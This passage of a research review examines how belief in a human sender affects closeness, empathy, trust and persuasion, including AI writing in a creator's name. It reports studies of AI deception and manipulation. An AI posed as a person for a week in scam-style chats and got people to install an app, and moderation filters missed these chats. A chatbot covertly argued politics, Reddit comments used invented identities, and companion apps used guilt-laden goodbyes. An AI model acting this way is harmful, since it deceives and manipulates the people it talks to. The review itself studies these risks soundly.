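| Small talk | Human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | Human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk | AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

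Each row compares PaLM 2's answers with the students' answers under the same label. When both were labelled human, PaLM 2's answers produced more closeness in deep talk than the students' did. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted the opposite, based on the common view that a model could handle small talk but not feelings. In small talk, the students scored higher, though that difference could be due to chance.

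The two deep-talk rows show the effect of belief, because people read the same sets of answers under different labels. Closeness averaged 4.17 when participants thought they were talking to a human and 3.72 when they thought they were talking to an AI. (The figures in the bottom row follow from the paper's averages for each label and each source.) Closeness seems to have fallen more under the AI label for PaLM 2's answers than for the students' answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

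People grew closer to their partner even under the AI label. Closeness rose by 1.21 points under the human label and by 1.03 under the AI label between the first rating, taken after three introductory answers about things like age and studies, and the final one. These figures imply that more than half of the final gap was already there at the first rating, so belief about the sender had much of its effect before anyone had answered a personal question. A fan who opens a message from a singer also holds a belief about the sender before reading the first word.

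#### Why invented students seemed closer than real ones

Kleinert and colleagues tried to explain the advantage of PaLM 2's answers by running software that counts words about the self, emotions and social life, as a rough measure of self-disclosure. PaLM 2's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 and the students' 32.3, with no significant difference in length. Participants felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher, and they disclosed slightly more about themselves in return. The researchers suggest that people hold back with strangers because a stranger might react badly or misuse what they hear, a risk a model doesn't face.

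The invented students' treasured memories seem to have drawn readers closer, as long as readers thought somebody had lived them. But the memories had never happened, so sharing them carried none of the risk a friend takes in confiding in you.

The explanation is plausible but weakly supported. It rests on an exploratory analysis of only twelve partners, and the partner's score accounted for about 6% of the variation in closeness. The paper's discussion also links participants' own self-disclosure to greater closeness, but its results show no significant link. The software cannot distinguish confessions from platitudes, so "I love my friends and my family" would get a very high score.

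The partner's self-disclosure cannot explain the effect of the label, since the answers were the same under both labels. But participants wrote more when they thought their partner was human, averaging 198 words compared with 182 when they thought it was an AI, and those who wrote more felt closer. Kleinert and colleagues think people were less motivated to engage with an AI, though they may equally have written less because they already felt less close.

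#### How much weight the result can bear

The label explained only about 1.5% of the variation in closeness. This corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.24, meaning that the gap between the two groups' averages was about a quarter of the typical spread of individual scores. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed in a human partner would feel closer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Nobody could see a difference that size in a single fan, but an operator writing to 100,000 fans might still profit from it.

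PaLM 2 was already dated when the paper came out, because the researchers had generated its answers in February 2024. Current models write far better, so the advantage of AI wording may well be larger now. That doesn't imply any change in the label effect, which comes from what people think about AI rather than how well it writes.

A more interesting limitation is that the answers were prepared in advance, so neither the students in the laboratory nor PaLM 2 had responded to anything a participant wrote. They were in the position of Horton and Wohl's talk-show hosts, yet people still came to feel closer to them. A system that reads each message and asks about the driving test could presumably make people feel closer still.

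Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust directly, with a game in which participants could give real money to their partner. The researchers dropped this measure because 47.4% of participants transferred the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse. The experiment therefore shows that believing in a human sender affects closeness, but not whether it makes people readier to rely on the sender. Experiments on compliance, such as one that ran scam conversations for a week, test that more directly.

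### Understanding, sharing and caring

The difference between saying something true about a person's feelings and having feelings about that person matters for what an AI label takes away. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the basic design, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute, and received a reply. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told half the participants that another participant had written theirs.

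People who thought a person had replied rated the message as more empathic and supportive than people who thought an AI had. According to the publisher's press release, Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, they also felt more comforted and understood, and less disturbed or annoyed. People still welcomed replies labelled as AI, but less than those labelled as human. The results held across different models, reply lengths and delays.

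The researchers then had the AI write replies that emphasised one of three kinds of empathy: understanding what someone feels (cognitive), feeling it too (affective), or caring and wanting to help (motivational). *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, an account from a co-author's institute, the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the label hardly affected ratings of the replies that showed understanding. People found the replies about shared feeling and care more empathic when they thought a human had sent them.

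This makes sense if people are treating the message as evidence. "You must have felt humiliated when he laughed" is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it, and the reader can check it against her own memory. But "I felt sick when I read this" can be true only if somebody read it and felt sick. Messages to fans rely heavily on claims about the sender's feelings, such as "I was worried about you" or "you made my day". These are also the easiest sentences for a model to produce, because they require no knowledge of the recipient.

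#### A replication and a near miss

Dora Zhao of Stanford University repeated the first of the nine studies with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (Zhao, 2025, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). The 272 people in the analysis again rated replies as more empathic when the replies were labelled as human, and the effect was somewhat larger than in the original. The gap was clear for shared feeling and care but not statistically significant for understanding, as in Rubin and colleagues' later studies. The replication was a class project with a modest sample, but it followed an analysis plan set out in advance, and the original authors had no part in running it.

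Festor and colleagues found less evidence of a label effect. They showed people relationship advice written by humans or by GPT-4 and either said that a human wrote it, said that AI wrote it, or gave no label. In their first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored higher for quality, understanding and care whatever the label, and the label made no significant difference to any rating. A second experiment, with 500 people, found only small label effects. They conclude that the language of a message matters more than beliefs about who wrote it.

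Their results are closer to those of the other studies than this conclusion suggests. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labeled as human and 3.91 when labeled as AI. The label's effect on quality just missed their strict significance threshold but would have met the usual one. The table gives the gaps in each experiment as Cohen's *d*. The values for Kleinert and colleagues and for Festor and colleagues are calculated from their published averages.

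| Experiment | People compared | What they rated | Advantage of the human label (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues, deep talk | 334 | Closeness to the partner | 0.24 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | Empathy of a reply to their own story | 0.34 |
| Zhao | 272 | Empathy of a reply to their own story | 0.47 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 486 | Quality of GPT-4's advice to someone else | 0.23 |

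All four effects are small to moderate and in the same direction. The two largest come from the experiments in which people read replies to their own stories. In Festor and colleagues' experiment, participants judged advice to an imaginary friend, so the advice wasn't presented as attention to them. The label seems likely to matter more to recipients than to onlookers, though four experiments with different texts and questions can't establish that.

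Their experiment also suggests that people may easily overlook a label. The researchers reminded participants three times during the task who had supposedly written the advice, or that there was no information about who wrote it. They still had to exclude 288 of 931 participants who could not recall what they had been told.

#### Suspecting a helping hand

Rubin and colleagues told some people that a human had replied to them, and some of these people came to suspect that the human had used AI. The stronger their suspicion, the less empathy and support they felt. The researchers had not prompted this suspicion, which makes the finding closer to real life but harder to interpret. Suspicion may have made a good reply feel less caring, or a reply that seemed a little hollow may have caused the suspicion. Zhao looked for the same pattern and found a weaker one that could have been due to chance.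 Zhao wonders whether people have become more relaxed about others using AI for help, but notes that the smaller sample could have missed a real effect.

### Somebody to read it

People also say they would give something up to have a human sender. When Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate AI reply or a delayed human one, many chose to wait. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the research that covers five of the studies, reports that some people were willing to wait up to two years. Nautilus gives the share as 40%, citing a talk by Anat Perry, one of the researchers.

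The length of the wait made no difference to what people chose. People who really had to wait would presumably mind two years more than a day, so the choices look more like a statement of what people value than a measure of how long they would actually wait. The other 60% wanted the chatbot's answer straight away.

In the last of those five studies, participants could get an immediate response from AI or wait for a human who would read their story but not reply. Some chose to wait for the human, again for up to two years. They would get no advice or well-chosen words, so they must have wanted somebody to know what had happened to them. A message that falsely implies that its apparent sender read your letter imitates this human attention, which better wording can't supply.

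Such preferences can coexist with a high opinion of AI's writing. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most experiments assign people to a human or an AI, whereas outside the laboratory people choose for themselves. It found that people tended to choose the human even though they rated the AI's replies higher.

One explanation is that the sender's effort makes a message a more credible signal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports a suggestion that people value empathy partly for the effort it takes.

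An experiment about a fictional friend called Taylor separated the effect of a friend's effort from the effect of disliking machines. Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei asked 208 adults to imagine they had been good friends with Taylor for years, and to write to Taylor about burnout, a conflict at work or a coming birthday. They told everyone that Taylor had drafted a thoughtful reply. They then told some participants that Taylor had revised it with AI, others that Taylor had revised it with help from a member of an online writing community, and the rest that Taylor had revised it alone.

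ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend* reports that people who heard about the AI thought Taylor had behaved less appropriately, were less satisfied with the friendship, and were less sure that Taylor liked them as a close friend. They reacted just as badly to help from the human stranger. In both cases they thought Taylor had put in less effort, and the less effort they perceived, the worse they felt about the friendship.

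So at least part of what looks like prejudice against AI is disappointment with the sender. If the same holds for creators, a subscriber who learns that a chatter wrote his messages should mind about as much as one who learns that a bot did. The comparison is not exact, because Taylor read the message and wrote the first draft, while a creator who leaves her inbox to an agency does neither.

### Recipients who are told nothing

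In all these experiments, the researchers told most participants who had supposedly written the message. With ordinary messages, the sender's name is usually the only clue, so Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, of the University of Michigan, included a group they told nothing about the message's authorship.

*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes two online experiments with about 1,300 American adults. In the first, 647 people each read one email: thanks from a friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter, or feedback from a colleague. One group was told that the sender had written it alone, another that a chatbot had written the exact text, and a third that it could be either. The last group was told nothing about who wrote it. Everyone then rated the sender on ten traits, including sincerity, friendliness and trustworthiness.

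People who knew about the chatbot rated the sender much lower, a drop called the disclosure penalty. Molnar reports in The Conversation that participants used words such as "lazy" and "insincere" for the sender when they knew AI had written the message, and "genuine" and "thoughtful" when they thought the sender had written the same text.

People who were told nothing about who wrote the message rated the sender as highly as people who knew a human had written it did. Even those told that it might be AI gave ratings much closer to the human group's than to the AI group's. Seven months later, in case suspicion had grown, the researchers ran a second experiment with 654 new people and new messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and got the same results.

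Nearly half of the first sample said they had used AI to write messages within the previous two weeks. Heavy users minded slightly less when they learned that a sender had done so too, but they were no more likely to suspect it when nobody mentioned it.

Participants in the second experiment also rated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the message reflected the sender's real feelings. The ratings of mental effort and accuracy accounted for the whole disclosure penalty, which agrees with the Taylor experiment. But each participant gave all these ratings in one sitting, so a general dislike of the sender could have lowered them all.

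In the earlier calculation about caring senders, even a slight suspicion of AI made a message much weaker evidence that the sender cared. Zhu and Molnar did not ask participants for probabilities, so their results can't be compared directly with that calculation. But their participants reacted only mildly to hearing that AI might have written the message, while someone who followed the calculation's reasoning would have reacted strongly. Molnar points out that heavy users of AI can come across as more articulate and polished unless they admit to using it, and suggests they have little reason to admit it.

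Whether rules can change that incentive depends on how disclosure works in practice, which these experiments did not test. They also used hypothetical, one-way messages, and participants had nothing to lose by misjudging a sender. The results show that people are not suspicious of everyday messages by default, but they don't rule out suspicion developing. Molnar thinks that high stakes or a bad experience may make people warier, as teachers have become with essays. Subscribers who have read about chatters may have become warier too, and the two who sued OnlyFans certainly had.

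Cloned voices, like those Indian candidates used in calls, are also hard to detect by ear. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested this in a 2025 paper called *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*. Their listeners judged a clone and the person it was made from to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The listeners did not know the speakers. Someone who has listened to a podcaster for hundreds of hours might notice a clone sooner, or might be less suspicious because the voice is familiar.

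### When a human sender is a drawback

Belief in a human sender can also make people uncomfortable, because a human who reads about your debts or your drinking may think less of you. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 people who received support from a human or an AI. People were less afraid of being judged after support from an AI, and this improved their well-being. Participants also found the AI more empathic than they had expected, which made its support seem more effective. The studies dealt with minor upsets, so the findings may not apply to grief or divorce.

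Their results are compatible with those of Rubin and colleagues because they concern a different part of the experience. A person may find a reply warmer because they believe a human wrote it, yet worry more about what that human now knows. Other research suggests that the belief makes no difference to some benefits. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt better after talking about their emotions for 25 minutes, whether they thought their partner was a person or a machine.

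A fan with something embarrassing to confess might find it easier to talk to an openly artificial version of a singer than to the real one. But if a message falsely appears to come from the singer herself, he will worry about her opinion of him as much as if she had read his letter.

Some fans have paid for simulated attention from a performer with little reason to think it was real. Universe, a South Korean fan app launched in early 2021, sold "private calls" in the AI-generated voices of K-pop stars. HanCinema's *New Service Provides AI-generated Celebrity Phone Calls* reports that about four million people had signed up before its release, and that it cost seven dollars a month with one call included. The customer picked a theme, such as healing, and received a call in the simulated voice of a star such as Cha Eun-woo, with up to 28 seconds of somewhat stiff encouragement along the lines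 of "tell me if you have trouble".

The advertising was not very clear about the nature of the calls, so some people may have hoped for more when they signed up. But someone who has just ordered a healing message from a menu can hardly think that the star decided to call. Fans were still very positive about the app, but their enthusiasm covered all its features, including the many ways to customise it, so it is only weak evidence about the calls. It does suggest that some fans value the voice and the little scene without believing that the star chose to call them.

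### An unknown human and a trusted one

The fans who bought those calls already had a bond with the star. None of the experiments above used a sender with whom participants had such a bond. The "human" in Rubin and colleagues' research was an anonymous participant, and in Kleinert and colleagues' an unknown student. Taylor was a fictional character presented as a friend of many years. The physicians come closest, since most people trust doctors, though readers had no history with these ones.

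The experiments therefore measure what a human sender adds compared with no human sender. A fan who receives a message in a singer's name believes that this particular singer wrote it. Among these experiments, only the Taylor study compares AI with a human stand-in such as a chatter, and for many fans the singer's own involvement may be nearly all that matters.

A prior bond could make the effect of the label larger. Most people can do without a stranger's sympathy, so learning that there was no stranger matters little to them, but a fan may have wanted the singer's attention for years. The bond could also make the effect smaller, because a fan who loves her voice and her jokes may be happy with a good imitation, as some of Universe's customers seem to have been, and may forgive her for using one. Fans probably differ, and an average over all of them could hide a group for whom the discovery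 is devastating.

Researchers could test what believing in a human sender adds by working with a willing creator. They would send AI-written replies to her actual followers and randomly tell each follower that she wrote the reply, that her staff did, or that AI did with her approval. The first group would have to believe that she had read their letters when she hadn't. Kleinert and colleagues told their participants the truth by email two weeks after they finished collecting data. Those participants had known the supposed student for only 15 minutes, so the truth might upset a creator's followers more.

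## From closeness to persuasion and compliance

A creator's agency earns money when a subscriber buys a video, not when he merely feels close to the creator. Similarly, a political campaign benefits when a voter goes to the polls. Communication researchers have long asked whether parasocial bonds make people easier to persuade, and several recent experiments have measured how well AI persuades. Almost none of this research has an AI make a request in the name of someone people already trust.

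### How a bond lowers resistance

People tend to resist when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. They think of objections (counter-arguing) and resent being told what to do (reactance). The communication scholar Emily Moyer-Gusé proposed in 2008 that a parasocial bond weakens this resistance, because advice doesn't feel like an order when it comes from someone who seems like a friend.

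In 2010, Moyer-Gusé and Robin Nabi tested part of this idea by randomly assigning students to watch either a television drama or a non-fiction programme about teenage pregnancy. The drama reduced reactance, apparently because students felt they were interacting with the characters and were less aware that the programme was trying to influence them. Students who identified with a character also did less counter-arguing. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how students felt about the characters, so the students who warmed to them may have been less resistant to begin with.

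Most of the other evidence is correlational, including the link between parasocial bonds and persuasion in Tukachinsky and colleagues' meta-analysis, so it has several possible explanations. A fan may buy a singer's shampoo because she trusts the singer. She may also have come to like the singer because they already had similar tastes, or have seen more of the advertisements because she watches every video. In addition, one of the 22 statements in the PRISM survey is "I usually agree with X", so part of any link between the bond and agreement comes from how researchers measure the bond.

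A better test is to have people follow someone new, as Kirill Chmel, Eunji Kim, John Marshall and colleagues did in *How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics* (2025). They encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024, and paid some participants to keep up with the content. Those paid to follow creators who at least sometimes discussed politics moved towards more liberal policy positions. Creators who mostly talked about other things seemed more trustworthy to participants, and each of their political videos had a larger effect. This suggests that trust earned through non-political content carries over to politics, although the two groups of creators also differed in what they said and how often.

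These figures all spoke to an audience, and none wrote to a follower about the follower's own life and then asked for something.

### A week of scam conversations

The closest experiment to that situation comes from research on fraud. In romance-baiting, a stranger befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied how criminals organise this work and whether AI could do it.

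Between 2022 and 2025, researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held more senior roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. New workers received scripts and training in how to give a target "emotional value". Once a target trusted a worker, the worker had to hand the conversation over to a senior colleague, who took the money.

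The often-repeated figure that 87% of scam labour consists of scripted conversation comes from a single division in Myanmar, where roughly 260 of about 300 staff made first contact with targets or built their trust. The interviews suggest that other operations divide the work similarly.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, where it polished and translated their messages and drafted replies from the chat history. None described a system that built trust from start to finish without a person, and some said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI. OnlyFans agencies that used Botly were at a similar stage in 2024.

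#### The experiment

Gressel and colleagues then compared a human operator with an AI system built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was the human operator and the other was the AI. Both had invented life stories and followed the same general plan, which was based on scammers' playbooks but limited to friendship.

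The AI system wrote short, casual messages with the occasional typo, waited before replying, and stayed offline overnight. Each day it received summaries of the earlier conversations, so it could follow up on something the participant had mentioned. It could also message a participant who had fallen silent. When it forgot somebody's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the participant accepted this.

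At the end of the week, participants filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. The AI scored higher overall (*p* = 0.007). A gap this large would be very unlikely if people trusted the two partners equally. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. The AI also scored higher on reliability and on trust in online conversation, but those gaps could have been due to chance. One participant called the AI's company "almost addictive".

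On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. According to the paper, 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked. Those percentages are closest to 10 and 4 of the 22 participants.

#### What 22 people can show

The difference in trust is fairly convincing for such a small sample, because each participant rated both partners. The difference in compliance is much less certain. Each person received both requests, so a statistical test has to compare the people who agreed to only one of them. The result therefore depends on how many people installed both apps, which Gressel and colleagues don't report. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people agreed only to the AI's request and nobody agreed only to the human's. A split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the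 four had turned the AI down, the split would be seven to one and the probability would rise to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some participants may simply have preferred the productivity app. The human operators had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas, so they might do better.

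The volunteers came from one researcher's university community and related networks. Of the 32 who enrolled, 10 dropped out. The researchers attribute this to time commitments or loss of interest rather than harm. Some of those who left may have found the conversations dull. Those who stayed had agreed to chat every day, so the experiment can't show whether an AI could hold the attention of someone with no such obligation.

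When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Participants may also have noticed something unusual about one partner without wondering whether it was a machine. That would fit Zhu and Molnar's finding that people rarely suspect AI in everyday messages unless somebody mentions it.

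The experiment shows that an AI from early 2025 could pass as a person for a week with most of these participants and earn at least as much trust as a briefly trained human. Kleinert and colleagues had found a similar advantage for AI in a 15-minute exchange of personal answers. Because participants believed that both partners were human, the experiment resembles an agency replacing its chatters with software. On this evidence, subscribers would trust the software at least as much as the chatters. But participants met both partners as strangers, whereas subscribers first came to trust a creator through her work.

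Trust and compliance also rose together, but there is no direct evidence that one caused the other. The researchers do not report whether the people who trusted a partner most were the ones who installed the app. Participants sent the AI roughly 70% to 80% of their messages, so some may have installed its app simply because they had spent more time with the AI.

#### Why filters missed the conversations

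Gressel and colleagues also tested moderation tools from Google, OpenAI and Meta on 250 invented week-long conversations of this kind. The tools correctly flagged none of them but raised some false alarms, in one case labelling an affectionate tease as harassment.

These tools screen mainly for abuse, threats and other openly harmful content, and a scammer building trust writes none of it. A scammer can ask "Did you sleep well?" in the same words as a friend. A filter that reads only the text can't distinguish the two, and it can't determine whether a message in a singer's name came from the singer. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at whole conversations for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money. This might catch some scams, though an ordinary subscription business could show a similar pattern.

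### Persuasion between strangers

Much larger experiments have shown that AI can persuade people who feel no bond with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which partner they had.

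The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champion debaters, many of whom could earn large bonuses. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
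| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

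Warmth appears to have mattered less. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This is evidence against closeness being the main route to persuasion, at least in a 14-minute argument about policy with a stranger.

An operator who wants fans to believe an AI is a singer has to make it write short messages at a human pace, as the AI in the WhatsApp study did, because a singer would not reply within a second with 300 words of statistics. In policy arguments, writing this way removed the AI's advantage over skilled people. The operator would therefore have to rely on fans' trust in the singer and on being able to write to every fan.

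#### From opinions to donations

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to either an AI or a professional fundraiser whose company had raised money for Save the Children for years, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p, compared with a conversation about something else. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Strangers can therefore get people to act as well as agree, though the participants were only giving away part of a small, unexpected bonus.

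Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a measurable effect. An operator who writes to a fan every day would not need the effect of one conversation to last for months, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

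Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against persuaders people already know and trust. They cite earlier research on text messages between friends, which suggests that an existing relationship can make a message unusually effective. If so, a well-liked creator might persuade her followers better than any anonymous AI could, and an AI writing in her name might share some of that advantage.

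### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Many people worry less about AI that argues openly than about AI that slowly and covertly shifts the opinions of people who use it every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters.

The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary-version group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

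| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from no change, but the broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to make its argument. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on those who did encounter it was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to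 raise the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it few, yet they were no more persuaded.

The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably widened the gap too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas someone in the hidden group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people with an opening in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect of encountering the argument was larger, at about 0.14 standard deviations, but still less than half that of the open conversation.

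These findings are evidence against the fear that small nudges from a chatbot add up, unnoticed, to a large change of opinion. The effect showed no sign of growing in weekly surveys. Participants in the hidden group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If a company had its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, users would presumably become more suspicious. However, the experiment covered only one policy, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

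Participants in this experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot but not what it was trying to do. Simulated personal attention instead hides who the message is from. A voter who receives a call in a candidate's cloned voice knows that the candidate wants his vote, and may be wrong only about whether the candidate has called him. An AI writing as a creator can likewise start the conversation, stay on topic and make requests openly, because fans expect creators to promote things. In these respects it is more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of nudges.

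The experiment offers little reassurance about this practice, but it also doesn't show that a trusted name would add anything to the 21 points. People who already trusted the chatbot seemed to respond somewhat more to the hidden arguments, with an effect of 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021 for the rest, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. This comparison also relies on trust in a useful product, which is a poor substitute for trust in a person.

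### Personal details and invented lives

Personalisation might make AI more persuasive even without a trusted name. The evidence is mixed, according to the literature review in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). One set of experiments found that messages were more persuasive when tailored to a reader's psychological profile, while a much larger project by Hackenburg and others found only small effects.

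A secret experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich suggests something similar. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a symbol called a delta to commenters who change their view. For some posts, the AI received a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier writing, while for others it saw only the post.

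*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that AI comments earned a delta 18% of the time with the personal information and 17% without it. Comments from a model trained to match the community's style earned one 9% of the time, and ordinary human comments 3%. The personal information made no detectable difference, but the AI used it only to choose arguments for a certain sort of person. That is very different from showing interest in someone's life, such as by asking how their driving test went.

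The comparison with human commenters also has two weaknesses. The software generated 16 replies to each post and picked the best, while many human commenters probably wrote theirs quickly. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that users later deleted. If users who disliked the AI's comment were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look better than it was.

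The AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to the forum's moderators, whose account appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience, and about 65% appealed to first-hand experience.

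A claim of this kind gives a stranger some of the credibility that a known figure has already earned. An argument about sexual violence carries more weight from somebody who says she has survived it, and few decent people would ask her to prove it. The invented lives plausibly helped to change minds, but the released comments don't show which experimental condition each came from, and nobody randomly varied whether a comment included a life story. According to the Zurich team, the forum's users never said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

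The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), Reddit banned the accounts, and the university told reporters that it would investigate and that the team had decided not to publish the results. The figures therefore come from a short summary of an unpublished study.

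### Being asked to stay

The requests so far concerned opinions, donations and apps, but many companies that sell conversation simply want the customer to keep talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, respond when a user says goodbye.

Researchers collected 200 responses from each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of responses used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, never did so. These rates come from conversations with a simulated user after four exchanges, so they may differ for people who have used an app for months.

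To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six replies to the goodbye and measured how long the person stayed. In a separate experiment, other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
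|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| It has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| It says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| It says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did, though the most effective one added less than a minute and a half. Curiosity explained much of the effect of promising one more thing, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The clingier and more forceful replies made people angry, and some stayed to object. Others stayed out of politeness, including one who reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

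The tactic that produced the most extra messages was also the one people minded least, and it did not make them any more inclined to abandon the app. Velez and colleagues' participants noticed even rare and restrained political arguments, so how easily people spot an attempt at influence seems to depend heavily on its form.

In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, which suggests that appeals to curiosity don't depend on a bond with the chatbot. But ten extra minutes are too few to form a close relationship, so the result provides little evidence about relationships that have lasted for years.

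A real person's name might matter most for guilt. Guilt explained none of the extra time in the first experiment, where everyone knew the companion was an AI they had just met. A participant who told it that it would now stop existing plainly did not feel responsible for it. A fan may feel very differently if he believes a singer he has followed for six years has written to say she is lonely tonight, because he thinks leaving would hurt her.

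### The same request from a trusted figure

None of these experiments made a request in the name of a real person whom participants already trusted. Researchers could test this with a willing creator's followers by adding a harmless request to the messages, such as asking them to donate part of their study payment to charity.

The creator would write to one randomly chosen group of followers herself, after reading something each of them had sent her. An AI would use the same information to write to a second group in her name without saying it was an AI, and to a third group with a clear statement that it was an AI acting with her approval.

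Comparing the first two groups would show whether the AI's requests get more or less compliance than hers when followers believe she is writing. Comparing the second and third would show how much compliance depends on concealing the AI. A fourth group could receive the request from an unknown person, to measure how much her name affects compliance. If the researchers also measured each follower's bond with her beforehand, they could check whether concealment affects devoted followers more than casual ones.

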